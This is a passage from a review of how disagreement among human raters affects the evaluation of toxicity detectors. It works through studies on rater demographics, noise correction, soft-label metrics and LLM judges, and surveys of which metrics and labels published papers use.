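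The model was trained on some ratings from every person, so it may have already learned from them anything that gender or age would add. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) addressed this objection by testing models on people whose ratings were not in the training data. It used five datasets, including POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and DICES-350, in which 104 people rated the safety of 350 conversations between humans and AI systems. Giving the models a new rater's age, gender, race and education barely improved their predictions.

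Demographic information helped the model with raters who were already in the training data, but mostly with those who had a combination of traits that no other rater in the test data shared. The combination effectively identified each of these raters. Giving the model an identification number for each rater helped much more, and adding demographics to the number brought no further improvement.

These results count against both demographic explanations of disagreement and the idea that it is mostly random error. A model can't predict random errors from a person's earlier labels, so if knowing who the rater is improves predictions for texts the model hasn't seen, raters must have habits that are consistent across texts. Those habits may be opinions about toxicity, but they may also be ways of using a five-point scale, or shortcuts such as flagging every comment that contains a swear word.

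The tests covered only people in the United States and a few broad traits. A model may also have missed patterns that exist. Orlikowski and colleagues expected group information to be more useful for texts about those groups, and Goyal and Sachdeva found differences in such texts. Maurer and colleagues likewise found that raters' characteristics mattered more in combination with particular kinds of text. In POPQUORN, for example, the number of hateful words in a comment affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. In a dataset that covers many topics, averaging can hide such differences.

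### Dividing disagreement between its causes

Differing standards probably cause most of the disagreement when careful raters give their own opinions of contested texts. Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests that they account for about three quarters of it, and that slips and unclear texts account for the rest. Rater identification numbers help predict ratings, which supports the view that much of the disagreement is stable. Broad demographic groups probably explain only a few per cent of individual variation, although they can matter more for texts about a particular group. For ordinary comments or unscreened raters, carelessness could easily be the largest cause, as Kennedy and colleagues had to discard almost a third of their raters.

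These estimates come from studies that weren't designed to be combined. Madhyastha and colleagues varied the context, Röttger and colleagues the instructions, and Kumar and colleagues the readers, and each study used different texts. The causes also affect one another. A reader's beliefs influence their judgment more when the text is unclear, and two people with the same values can answer a vague question differently. Adding up the percentages could therefore count the same disagreement twice.

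A single experiment could separate most of the causes:

1. Several hundred people rate the same texts, some chosen at random from a real site and some because they are contested. Since everyone sees everything, differences between raters can't come from having seen different texts.
2. They rate some of the texts again a few weeks later. Their self-consistency shows how much of the disagreement is wavering.
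3. For each rater, a random half of the texts come with the preceding conversation, and the question is always about the comment alone. This would avoid the main problem in Madhyastha and colleagues' comparison.
4. Everyone gives a personal opinion and, in a separate session, applies a written rule. If people agree under the rule but still hold different opinions, the rule has settled the label without settling the disagreement.
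5. Raters who disagree see each other's answers and reasons, as in ToxiREX, and say whether they had made a mistake.

DICES-350 nearly meets the first condition, because almost all of its raters judged every conversation. A first round with 400 raters and 350 texts would produce 140,000 ratings, about as many as Maurer and colleagues analysed from D3CODE.

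## Whether the choice of label changes scores and rankings

If readers keep disagreeing about a text, a detector's score depends on whose labels its developers test it against. For example, ten readers might label 100 comments. All ten agree that 60 are harmless and 20 are toxic. On the other 20, the same six readers always say toxic and the other four always say harmless. System A flags the 20 comments that everyone calls toxic and the 20 contested ones. System B flags only the 20 that everyone calls toxic.

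| Test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against the majority label | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| F1 against the four dissenters' labels | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy against each reader's own labels, averaged over all ten | 0.92 | 0.88 |

B misses half of the 40 comments that the majority label marks as toxic, and half of A's 40 flags are false alarms by the dissenters' labels. The last row is an average across the ten readers because A agrees with six of them on all 100 comments and with the other four on 80, while B agrees with the six on 80 and with the four on all 100.

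So the ranking of two systems can reverse without any reader changing their mind. But A scores higher on average across all ten readers, as it does against the majority label. B would be the better choice only if the dissenters' views should count for more, for instance because the contested comments were in their dialect and the other six readers mistook it for rudeness.

The reversal also depends on the same people dissenting each time. Suppose instead that the dissent rotates, so that each reader is outvoted on eight of the 20 contested comments. The vote counts on each comment stay the same, and so do the majority and soft labels. But A now agrees with each reader on 92 comments and B on 88, so no reader would be better off with B.

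A and B could be the same detector with two thresholds. If it gives the contested comments a score of 0.6 and the unanimously toxic ones a score of 1, a threshold of 0.5 produces A and a threshold of 0.9 produces B. Both would have the same ROC-AUC, so the reversal would come from the choice of threshold and not from a difference in how well the systems separate toxic comments from the rest.

### Testing on men's and women's labels

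In 2017, Binns and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on Wikipedia's toxicity ratings. For each comment that both men and women had rated, they drew ten raters from one gender at random, with replacement, and averaged their scores. They made ten training sets from men's ratings, ten from women's and ten from an even mix, and trained a simple word-based classifier on each. They then tested all 30 classifiers on unseen comments with labels from men, from women and from both. The table shows the true positive rate (recall).

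| Classifiers trained on | Tested on women's labels | Tested on men's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men's labels | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Women's labels | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Switching the test labels changed recall by four points, while switching the training labels changed it by one. The order of the classifiers stayed the same. Those trained on women's labels did slightly better on both test sets, and those trained on the mix had the highest recall on all three.

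The first two kinds of classifier had lower recall on women's labels, which means that they produced more false negatives by missing more of the comments that women found toxic. Binns and colleagues call these classifiers unfair to women, saying that they produce more false positives on women's labels. But more false positives would have lowered the true negative rate, which was similar for both sets of labels.

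The direction of another result is also doubtful. Women's average toxicity score was 0.043 lower than men's, and Binns and colleagues conclude that women found the comments less toxic. But on the scale the raters saw, −2 meant "very toxic", so unless the researchers reversed the scale, the lower score means that women found the comments more toxic. Liu and colleagues' count, in which women flagged more comments than men did, also suggests this.

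The recall gap may come mostly from noisy test labels rather than from what women find toxic. Only 28.6% of the workers were women, while 55.6% were men, so a typical comment probably had about three ratings from women. Drawing ten ratings from those three people doesn't make the average more reliable, and any classifier will score lower when the test labels are noisy.

Scores also fall when developers replace the majority label with every annotator's rating. Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues (2018) compared three versions of a simple classifier on Wikipedia comments in *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations*. They resampled the comments so that contested ones were as common as clear ones.

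| Training data | Accuracy on majority labels | Accuracy on individual ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Individual ratings | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Individual ratings with raters' age, gender and education | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Each version lost six or seven points, but the versions stayed within a point of each other on both tests. A developer choosing between them would have learned almost nothing from the switch, but a site relying on the 0.76 would have overestimated its detector's performance.

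### Grouping raters by how often they dissent

An average over all raters can hide poor accuracy for the people who disagree with the majority most often. Balayn and Bozzon compared accuracy across groups of Wikipedia raters, grouped first by how often they disagreed with the majority and then by age, gender and education. The unfairness score is the standard deviation of the group averages. "Evenness" in the table is 1 minus that score, so higher is better.

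| Model | Evenness, by dissent | Accuracy, by dissent | Evenness, by demographics | Accuracy, by demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Trained on individual ratings and rater traits | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Hypothetical perfect model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros for the perfect model don't fit the formula. A model that is always right has the same accuracy for every group, so its standard deviation is 0 and its evenness should be 1. Balayn and Bozzon probably reported the standard deviation instead. The figures for the other two models must be evenness scores, because accuracies between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation as high as 0.93.

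The first model performed more evenly across demographic groups because it received no information about the raters. Dissent was about equally common in each group, so the model made similar numbers of mistakes in all of them. The second model did better for groups that had supplied more training data.

The choice of raters matters as much as the choice of groups. The first model was least accurate for the raters who disagreed most with the majority, and the second reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. If the test data had come only from raters who usually agreed with the majority, both models would have looked unbiased.

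Poor accuracy for the group that dissents most could also come from careless ratings, though, which no model can predict.

### Correcting for raters who contradict themselves

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, developed a way to remove some of this noise before scoring a detector. They scored the detector against each rater's primary label, the label that rater would choose most often if they judged the same comment many times, attentively and with no memory of earlier answers. Their main example used Jigsaw's set of 1.8 million news-site comments, each rated by four to ten people. The set includes 100,696 ratings of comments that the same person had already rated.

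1. Estimate *p*, the chance that a rating differs from the rater's primary label. If each answer departs from the primary label independently, a rater's two answers differ with probability *r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), so

   *p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2

   Few comments had enough repeats for a separate estimate, so Gordon and colleagues pooled comments with similar votes. Where 55% to 60% of raters had said toxic, *r* was 0.291, which makes *p* about 0.18.
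2. Remove this noise from each comment's vote. With a yes-or-no label,

   corrected share = (observed share − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*)

For a comment that six of ten raters called toxic, this gives 0.42 / 0.65, or about 65%. If the minority's share is no bigger than *p*, the correction removes the minority. The method then draws ten new labels for each comment from the corrected shares, and calculates precision, recall or any other score by comparing the detector's single answer with each of the ten labels.

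Gordon and colleagues give different numbers for the six-to-four comment: 54% toxic, 28% not toxic and 18% non-primary. These agree with the formula because, without the non-primary labels, the ratio of toxic to not toxic is about 65 to 35.

They applied the method to a real detector from a public competition and to an imaginary one that always predicts the majority label.

| Score | Real detector, majority labels | Real detector, corrected labels | Majority predictor, corrected labels |
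|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 | 0.734 |
| Precision | 0.527 | 0.514 | 0.774 |
| Recall | 0.827 | 0.499 | 0.494 |

The paper's headline drop from 0.95 to 0.73 compares two different detectors. The 0.95 is the best published ROC-AUC on majority labels, and the 0.73 is the imaginary majority predictor's score. The real detector's drop from 0.973 to 0.726 is a cleaner comparison, and slightly larger.

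The most informative figure is the majority predictor's recall, which would be 1 on majority labels but is 0.494 on corrected ones. About half of all "toxic" judgments were therefore on comments that the majority called harmless, and a site that followed the majority perfectly would leave those comments up.

The method doesn't lower every score this much. The majority predictor's accuracy was 99.7% for choosing the meaning of an ambiguous word and 91.1% for sorting small photographs into ten categories, but only 62.6% for judging the credibility of articles about climate science.

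The size of the correction is uncertain. The majority predictor's ROC-AUC on toxicity was 0.697 with no correction for noise, and 0.806 when Gordon and colleagues estimated the noise from patterns across raters instead of from repeated ratings. They also checked the method on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times, using each person's most frequent answer as their primary label. The correction brought ROC-AUC 35.5% closer to the value it should have had, so most of the error remained.

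Gordon and colleagues describe the majority predictor's scores as the highest that any classifier could achieve. This is true of accuracy, but not of recall, on which the real detector scored slightly higher, or of ROC-AUC, which rises when a detector ranks contested comments between the clearly toxic and the clearly harmless. In the 100-comment example, if each reader's label counts as correct for that reader, System A's yes-or-no decisions have a ROC-AUC of 0.94. A detector that scored each comment by the share of readers who called it toxic would reach 0.98. The gap between 0.73 and 1 therefore overstates how much of a detector's shortfall is unavoidable.

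The repeated ratings also help to show how much disagreement comes from raters wavering in their own judgments. On comments that split raters six to four, two different raters disagree roughly half the time, and raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time. Wavering would then account for more than half of the disagreement about these comments. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, slips and unclear texts seemed to cause only about a quarter of the disagreement, but the raters had a written rule, which may have settled many cases on which people would otherwise waver.

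### Scoring the predicted split

Another option is to ask the detector for the share of raters who would call a comment toxic and compare its answer with the soft label. Two common measures are cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *p*ₖ is the share of raters who chose label *k* and *q*ₖ is the share that the detector predicted, then

cross-entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ

Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ Σ *p*ₖ log(*p*ₖ/*m*ₖ) + ½ Σ *q*ₖ log(*q*ₖ/*m*ₖ)

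where *m*ₖ is halfway between *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ. Lower is better for both. Cross-entropy punishes confident mistakes heavily, and its minimum depends on how divided the raters were. Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two splits match and, with natural logarithms, never exceeds 0.69.

The lava comment has a soft label of 0.6 toxic and 0.4 not toxic. If a detector predicts a 0.95 probability that it is toxic, the cross-entropy is −0.6 × log 0.95 − 0.4 × log 0.05 ≈ 1.23. The table compares this prediction with two others.

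| Predicted share calling it toxic | Cross-entropy | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Decision at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.097 | flag |
| 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.001 | flag |
| 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.011 | let pass |

The lowest possible cross-entropy for this comment is 0.67. The first two predictions count the same under F1 because both lead to the majority's decision. The third leads to the decision that six of the ten raters would reject, yet both soft-label measures rank it well above the first. A detector could therefore rank above another on cross-entropy but below it on F1.

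Gordon and colleagues object to cross-entropy because a site must eventually keep or remove a comment, and a detector that predicted every split among raters perfectly would still produce decisions that many users disliked. The objection is weaker if moderators see the score, because they can treat a predicted 0.55 differently from a predicted 0.95. Soft-label measures also count careless votes as part of the truth, and a split among a few raters is a poor estimate of the split among a site's users.

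Researchers have used these measures in shared tasks, competitions in which teams test their systems on the same data. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), known as Learning With Disagreements, used datasets on subjective questions such as whether a text is offensive or misogynistic. It ranked entries by cross-entropy and also reported F1 against the majority label. In the 2025 edition, teams had to predict both the split of labels and the labels of individual raters. The tasks covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another, so the results are only indirect evidence about toxicity.

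### Raters who would accept either answer

All these measures use ratings in which each person picked one answer. But someone who reads "I will take this bitch out" without context may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from disagreement between raters because a single rater can find both answers reasonable.

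Guerdan and colleagues studied how the choice of label affects language models that replace human raters in judging the output of other AI systems. Developers usually choose these models by how often they agree with human labels. If a person and a model both consider two answers reasonable but choose different ones, they will appear to disagree.

Suppose 20% of raters think only "toxic" is reasonable, 50% think only "not toxic" is, and 30% would accept either. If the raters who would accept either split evenly when forced to choose one, 35% of the ratings will be "toxic" and the gold label will be "not toxic", even though half of the raters would have accepted "toxic". A cautious site might want to remove any comment that half its readers could reasonably call toxic, but it can't identify such comments from the forced answers, because raters who were all certain could also produce a vote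 of 35 to 65.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the missing information from forced answers unless the instructions tell undecided raters what to do. Adding a "maybe" option would be enough if raters know to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. Researchers can instead let raters select every answer they would accept.

Guerdan and colleagues compared commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including the toxicity of news-site comments. They asked each model for a single answer and, separately, for every acceptable answer. They checked how often each model would make the same decision as human raters about whether to suppress a text.

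On the toxicity task, Mistral AI's Mistral Small ranked first of eight judge models when people and models could accept several answers, but seventh when they had to choose one. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small's were. Across all tasks, the usual method picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than those picked by the researchers' own method.

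Some rankings stayed the same. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the same judge came out best on both the standard agreement measure and the practical test.

The human side of this comparison is partly simulated. The datasets contained only forced answers, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed a probability that a rater who gave one answer would also have accepted the other, and varied that probability over the range they had observed in the models. The toxicity result shows that indeterminacy could reverse a ranking under plausible assumptions, but not which judge would have won if anyone had asked the raters for all their acceptable answers.

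When that probability was below about 0.2 to 0.3, Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human split, which is based on forced answers, did nearly as well as the measure based on acceptable answers. It ranks judges in the same order as cross-entropy because it equals cross-entropy minus a quantity fixed by the human votes. Collecting both kinds of answer for just 100 texts was also almost as good as having them for the whole dataset, so a developer who already has a large set of forced answers doesn't need to replace it.

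### When the order changes

Rankings can change even when every reader counts equally. In the 100-comment example, suppose two systems agree with the majority except that System C misses five of the unanimously toxic comments and System D misses ten of the contested ones. C has the higher accuracy on majority labels, 0.95 to 0.90, but D is ahead by 0.90 to 0.87 when accuracy is averaged over the ten readers' own labels.

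D scores higher because fewer readers disagree with its mistakes. When ten readers split six to four on a comment, the majority's decision matches six of them and the opposite decision matches four, a difference of two. When all ten agree, the difference is ten. One mistake on a unanimous comment therefore loses as many matches as five mistakes on six-to-four comments, but scoring against majority labels counts every mistake equally.

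With this mix of comments, a detector that leads its rival by more than 16 points on majority accuracy is guaranteed to be better for the average reader too. A contested comment counts only 0.2 as much under the average reader's labels as under majority labels, so in the worst case, where the detector did better on all 20 contested comments, it loses 0.8 × 20 = 16 points of its lead. For the four dissenters, each of those comments counts against the detector instead of in its favour, so the lead would have to exceed 2 × 20 = 40 points.

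Smaller leads often survive a change of label too, because two detectors may make the same proportion of their mistakes on contested comments. The classifiers that Binns and colleagues compared all used the same method on the same words, as did Balayn and Mavridis's, so they probably made mistakes on similar comments. This would explain why new test labels lowered their scores without changing their ranking. Guerdan and colleagues' judges came from several companies and broke ties in different ways, and some of them changed rank.

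If one detector matches the majority's decision on every comment where its rival does, and on some others, it will always be at least as good for the average reader, but it can still be worse for a minority. System A has this advantage over System B, yet B would still serve the four dissenters better.

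## What published papers measure

A developer who scores a detector only against majority labels can't tell whether it works worse for a minority of readers. In 2019 Balayn and Bozzon wrote that machine-learning papers on toxicity used only traditional performance metrics such as precision and recall. They named one exception, the 2017 experiment in which Binns and colleagues tested classifiers on men's and women's labels.

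### What the 2019 claim covers

Balayn and Bozzon made the claim in passing in a paper about how to design better tests. They don't say how many papers they read or how they chose them, so the claim is two specialists' impression of their field rather than a count.

Their exception suggests that the claim is about labels rather than metrics. Binns and colleagues used true positive and true negative rates, which are as traditional as precision, but took the new step of calculating them separately on the labels of two groups of readers. An F1 score can also test how well a detector serves different readers if developers calculate it against each reader's own labels. Even an unusual metric can't do this if they calculate it against the majority label. This complicates the later surveys, because counting the metrics in a paper is easier than working out whose labels were used to calculate them.

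Binns and colleagues weren't the only researchers to compare a detector with something other than a majority label. Wulczyn and colleagues, whose Wikipedia data Balayn and Bozzon used, had already measured how closely their model's scores followed the share of raters who saw an attack. Balayn had also tested classifiers on individual ratings in a 2018 paper with Mavridis and others, so by that standard "almost only" would have been more accurate than "only".

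The claim has a less familiar second half, which is that no toxicity paper checked the "specifications" of its dataset. Balayn and Bozzon list seven steps for anyone building a test set for a subjective task:

1. Decide what counts as bias in this application, and choose a metric for it.
2. Decide which traits of the readers to record.
3. Set the mix of raters, so that each relevant group is large enough to measure.
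4. Set the mix of texts, so that they resemble those the detector will meet in use.
5. Set the number of labels that each group of raters should give each text.
6. Collect the texts first, then recruit the raters and gather their labels.
7. Publish these choices together with the mix of texts, raters and labels actually obtained.

The Wikipedia data fall short on several of these. They include 1,862 raters aged 18 to 30 but only 30 over 60. Each comment has about ten ratings, but even dividing raters into two genders, three age groups and three levels of education gives 18 groups. A researcher studying how older women with little schooling judged a particular comment would usually find no ratings from them.

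### Metrics and labels in 219 papers

Balayn, Yang and colleagues (2021) published the first systematic counts two years later, in *Automatic Identification of Harmful, Aggressive, Abusive, and Offensive Language on the Web*. They searched five databases of academic papers for terms such as "toxic", "hate speech" and "cyberbullying" combined with words such as "detection" and "annotation". They removed papers on spam, trolling and other subjects outside their scope, followed up the reference lists of the rest, and ended with 219 papers. They did most of the searching at the end of 2018 and added papers from 2019 and 2020 while revising the survey, so it probably covers those two years less fully.

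| Metric | Share |
|---|---|
| F1 | 23.8% |
| Recall | 22.9% |
| Precision | 20.5% |
| Accuracy | 14.3% |
| ROC-AUC | 7.9% |
| True negative, false negative and false positive rates | 4% |

The survey doesn't state what these are percentages of. They add up to 93.4%, which suggests that they are shares of all the times a paper used a metric. If they were shares of papers, the total should be well over 100%, because papers usually report precision, recall and F1 together. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that only a quarter of papers used F1. The two kinds of share are related by

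share of papers using a metric = share of metric uses × average number of metrics per paper

If papers reported an average of three metrics each, F1 would have appeared in about 71% of them. The average can't have been above 4.2, because that would put F1 in more than 100% of papers.

On this reading, the six traditional entries account for about 93% of metric use, which fits the 2019 claim well. The rest includes Cohen's kappa, mean squared error and several measures that only one or two papers used. Two papers reported a rank correlation, one of them by Wulczyn and colleagues. Balayn and colleagues also mention that an unspecified number of researchers turned the raters' votes into a continuous score, to see whether a model had learned the split of opinion or only the majority's view.

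The counts of how researchers made their labels are stronger evidence. Seventy-four of the papers used crowdsourcing, and 50 of those explained how they merged the ratings of different people. All but one of the 50 produced binary labels. The survey gives the methods mostly as percentages, which correspond to whole numbers of papers:

| How the paper merged its ratings | Papers |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 39 (78%) |
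| Discarded texts without full agreement | 5 (10%) |
| Its own rules for different patterns of votes | 4 (8%) |
| Weighted majority vote | 1 |
| Kept the percentage of raters | 1 |

The paper in the last row is again by Wulczyn and colleagues. In the other 49 papers, a detector had only one answer per text to match, unless someone went back to the original ratings.

These 50 papers are less than a quarter of the survey's sample and may not be typical, since a team that explains its procedure may also be more careful about it. The count also concerns how datasets were made. A team could have published binary labels and still tested its detector on individual ratings, and the survey gives no figure for how many did. But according to the survey, most papers treated binary labels as the truth when they evaluated a detector.

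Researchers knew that their raters disagreed. Many published a kappa or another agreement coefficient, and Balayn and colleagues found that a high proportion of these values were under 0.6 when three or five people rated each text. Researchers who reported a coefficient used it to judge the quality of the data, but most then scored their detectors as if every label were equally certain. Some of the disagreement was probably avoidable, because only 32% of the 74 crowdsourcing papers mentioned giving raters a definition of what they were looking for.

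### Training on disagreement without testing for it

While most toxicity researchers merged their ratings, a smaller group argued for keeping them separate. Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) published what they describe as the first survey of this work, *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*. The researchers it covers had no common vocabulary, and a keyword search would have missed many of them, so Frenda and colleagues put out a public call in 2022 and collected suggestions for about six months, mainly by email and on Twitter. They added material from two shared tasks on learning from disagreement and 15 papers from a new workshop. This produced 40 publications, and they kept 37.

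A large share of the 37 deal with toxic language or other highly subjective material. However, a public call mostly reaches people who already care about the subject, so the number shows only that such work existed by 2022. It can't be compared with the 219 papers in the earlier survey to get a percentage.

Frenda and colleagues also describe related papers that they left out. These use disagreement between raters to train a better classifier, for example by making it less confident about contested texts, but typically test it on merged labels. A paper about disagreement can therefore still report how well its model matches the majority. Other researchers do test on individual labels. In 2022, for example, Aida Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each rater's answers separately and compared the predictions with that rater's actual answers.

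In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) surveyed 117 papers on disagreement between raters, most of them published since 2018. They searched academic databases for phrases such as "annotator disagreement" and "perspectivist NLP" (natural language processing), then followed citations from influential papers. They classed 40 papers as mainly about building models that learn from disagreement, 30 about where it comes from, 24 about datasets that keep the individual ratings, and only 14 about evaluation. Many of the modelling papers also include tests, but even specialists have done far more work on building these models than on deciding how to judge them.

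Xu and Jurgens also found that most fairness evaluations in this literature are descriptive. Such an evaluation might show, as Binns and colleagues did, that a detector has lower recall on women's labels than on men's, but it doesn't establish how large a gap would be acceptable or whether equal recall is the right goal. Xu and Jurgens suggest borrowing criteria from machine learning fairness research, such as equal opportunity, which requires the same true positive rate for every group. For toxicity, this could mean that a detector must catch the same share of the comments that each group of readers finds toxic. A detector could meet that standard and still remove many more comments that one group considers harmless, so a developer would have to defend the choice of criterion as well as report the result.

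### Seven requirements and the papers that test them

Khurana and colleagues drew up seven desiderata, or things that a model for subjective tasks should do, and recorded which of them each of 64 papers explicitly set out to evaluate. The table below applies the desiderata to toxicity. One paper can count towards several rows. The counts come from the appendix, which lists 63 papers, although the text gives 64.

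| A model should | In toxicity detection, for example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognise when a text calls for more than one answer | separate "I hate boomers" from abuse that everyone condemns | 7 |
| 2. Recognise whether the text is ambiguous, open to several valid judgments, or both | see that "I will take this bitch out" lacks context, while the boomers sentence is clear but divisive | 3 |
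| 3. Recognise why | identify the doubt about whether hate speech can target an age group | 6 |
| 4. Predict the judgments accurately | predict a given reader's label, or the labels of a group | 57 |
| 5. Match how common each opinion is | give 60% to "toxic" when six readers in ten would say so | 5 |
| 6. Represent all perspectives, including those of minorities | be as accurate for readers from a small group as for the rest | 14 |
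| 7. Convey this without making the model harder to use | show a moderator that readers are split without slowing the moderator down | 0 |

The fourth, fifth and sixth requirements are different tests of the same output. A detector that correctly predicts that 60% of readers will find a comment toxic has met the fifth requirement for that comment. It may still fail the sixth if it can't predict that most of those readers belong to the group the comment mocks.

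The counts for the second and third rows include papers that did not directly test the requirement. Khurana and colleagues say in their text that none of the papers explicitly tests whether a model can recognise the type of subjectivity. The three papers marked in the appendix compared a model's performance on different types of text, which shows where the model does badly but not whether it can tell the types apart. For the third requirement, they identify only one direct test, in which models had to produce and recognise the possible readings of ambiguous sentences as part of a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The other papers in that row mostly examined which words had influenced a prediction, or sorted texts by hand according to why people disagreed about them.

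The gap at the third requirement could matter to anyone who deploys a toxicity detector. A model may predict disagreement well on its test set by learning that comments containing a certain word tend to divide raters. If it hasn't learned what the raters disagreed about, it may fail when the same disagreement arises over a new word. None of the 64 papers tested how failing one requirement affects performance on the next.

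No paper tested the seventh requirement, which can conflict with the sixth. A tool that listed every possible view of a comment would represent everybody, but a moderator reviewing hundreds of comments might ignore it. Khurana and colleagues recommend using methods from research on how people use computers, since a metric calculated from labels can't measure whether the display helped.

The three most common types of metric in the 64 papers were F1, accuracy, and measures of the distance between a predicted and an actual split in ratings. Individual raters were the most common target of evaluation, ahead of demographic groups. Researchers who reject the single gold label still use F1 to check predictions about one person, which is further evidence that the formula matters less than the labels.

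The sample can't show how common any of this is in toxicity research. Khurana and colleagues searched for "subjectivity", "disagreement", "perspectivism" and "persona prompting" (having a language model answer as if it were a particular kind of person), then followed references from key papers. This search would have missed a typical paper that trains a hate-speech detector, scores it against majority labels and never mentions disagreement. The 64 papers also include many on other subjects, such as language models' political opinions. Khurana and colleagues call their search indicative and not exhaustive. After the team compared its decisions on 14 papers, usually only one member classified each paper, so a second reader might have classified some differently.

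### Fairness tests in hate-speech research

According to a summary by Vergani (2026) in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, a 2026 review of hate-speech detection by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy covered 56 peer-reviewed studies published between 2017 and 2025. They scored each study against ten quality criteria and followed PRISMA, a set of guidelines for reporting how a review found and selected its studies.

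They found that 20 of the 56 studies (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, while 44.6% reported what their models cost to run. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report on fairness, so practice seems to be changing.

The 35.7% probably overstates how many studies looked at differences between readers. A fairness analysis in this field usually concerns the people a text mentions, not its readers, so a study can do one thoroughly with a single gold label per text. Vergani gives no separate figure for studies that tested a detector on different readers' labels. The criterion might also have missed any study that compared its predictions with the raters' split without calling this fairness, so the 35.7% is not a strict upper limit.

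Machine-learning papers on other subjects also favor familiar metrics. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them, including FAccT, which is devoted to fairness, accountability and transparency. It appeared more than half the time at both. At the third, a conference on health, ROC-AUC was more common. Fewer than 5% of papers used log loss, which has the same formula as cross-entropy. The language model may have misread some of the papers, but occasional mistakes wouldn't explain a gap between more than 50% and less than 5%.

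This makes it harder to infer what a team believes about toxicity from its choice of metric. A team that reports accuracy or F1 may think every comment has one correct label, or it may be doing what other teams do.

### Two evaluations from 2026

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a careful example of the standard procedure. It studies how toxic arguments about generative AI are on Reddit, using posts from November 2022 to June 2026. Some posts came from communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, and others from general communities about the technology.

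Three members of the team, each with at least three years' experience researching online toxicity, independently labelled 766 posts. They used a definition close to Dixon's and added written rules for borderline cases. For example, criticism of an AI company counted as toxic only if it became rude or insulting. On posts from the polarised communities, Fleiss' kappa was 0.69. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.83. The three then discussed their disagreements until each post had one label.

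The team scored ten detectors against those labels, using accuracy, precision, recall, three versions of F1 and Cohen's kappa. The two most interesting results came from models made by OpenAI:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Zhang and colleagues chose GPT-5.4-mini because it agreed best with the human labels. They used it to label about 336,000 posts and found that 30.0% of those in the polarised communities were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones.

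The scores show that GPT-5-mini was stricter than GPT-5.4-mini. The three researchers had labelled 112 of the 766 posts toxic. From the precision and recall, GPT-5-mini must have flagged about 220 posts and GPT-5.4-mini about 120. By the researchers' standard, half of GPT-5-mini's flags were false alarms. Someone more easily put off by online arguments might agree with many of those flags and find GPT-5-mini the better detector. The published scores can't test this because they all use the same final labels.

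Labels from different readers would be especially informative in this study. In communities that support AI, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose it, while in those that oppose AI, the largest share attacked its supporters. Members of the two camps may well disagree about which of these posts are rude and which are fair criticism. If so, the 30.0% rate reflects the standard of three researchers, and each camp would arrive at its own rate. The comparison between communities is probably more reliable than the rate itself, since only a very different standard would erase a gap of almost seven to one.

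The procedure was still reasonable, because the team needed one consistent definition to compare 25 communities, and they wrote most of it down. If toxicity is defined by a policy, discussing the disagreements was a sensible way to find out what the rules implied. But the evaluation measures agreement with that policy, and has the same form as the evaluations Balayn and Bozzon described seven years earlier.

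The 2026 comparison by Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos also measured agreement with each dataset's gold labels. These were a natural choice because the study concerned definitions of hate speech rather than readers.

### Whether the 2019 claim still holds

The claim, taken literally, was slightly too strong in 2019 and is now false. Since then, Gordon and colleagues have scored detectors against labels corrected for raters' inconsistency, and a SemEval competition has ranked entries by how well they predicted the split between raters. Khurana and colleagues found at least 14 papers that examined how well models represent different groups. One, from 2024, compared how people in different countries label hate speech in English.

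The second half of the claim is also less accurate now. Several datasets record who the raters were and keep their individual answers, including the large American one by Kumar and colleagues and the one Kennedy and colleagues built for their hate-speech scale. Developers who want to test a detector on different readers' labels have far more data to choose from than in 2019.

The claim that the typical toxicity paper doesn't test for subjectivity was well supported up to about 2020, when roughly 93% of the metrics used were traditional ones and 49 of 50 papers had reduced their ratings to binary labels. The claim is probably still true, but the evidence for recent years is thinner. That evidence consists of individual examples, a review that counted a different kind of fairness test, and surveys of researchers who had already rejected the usual approach. None of these surveys covered a broad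 sample of recent toxicity papers and recorded whose labels each one used for testing.

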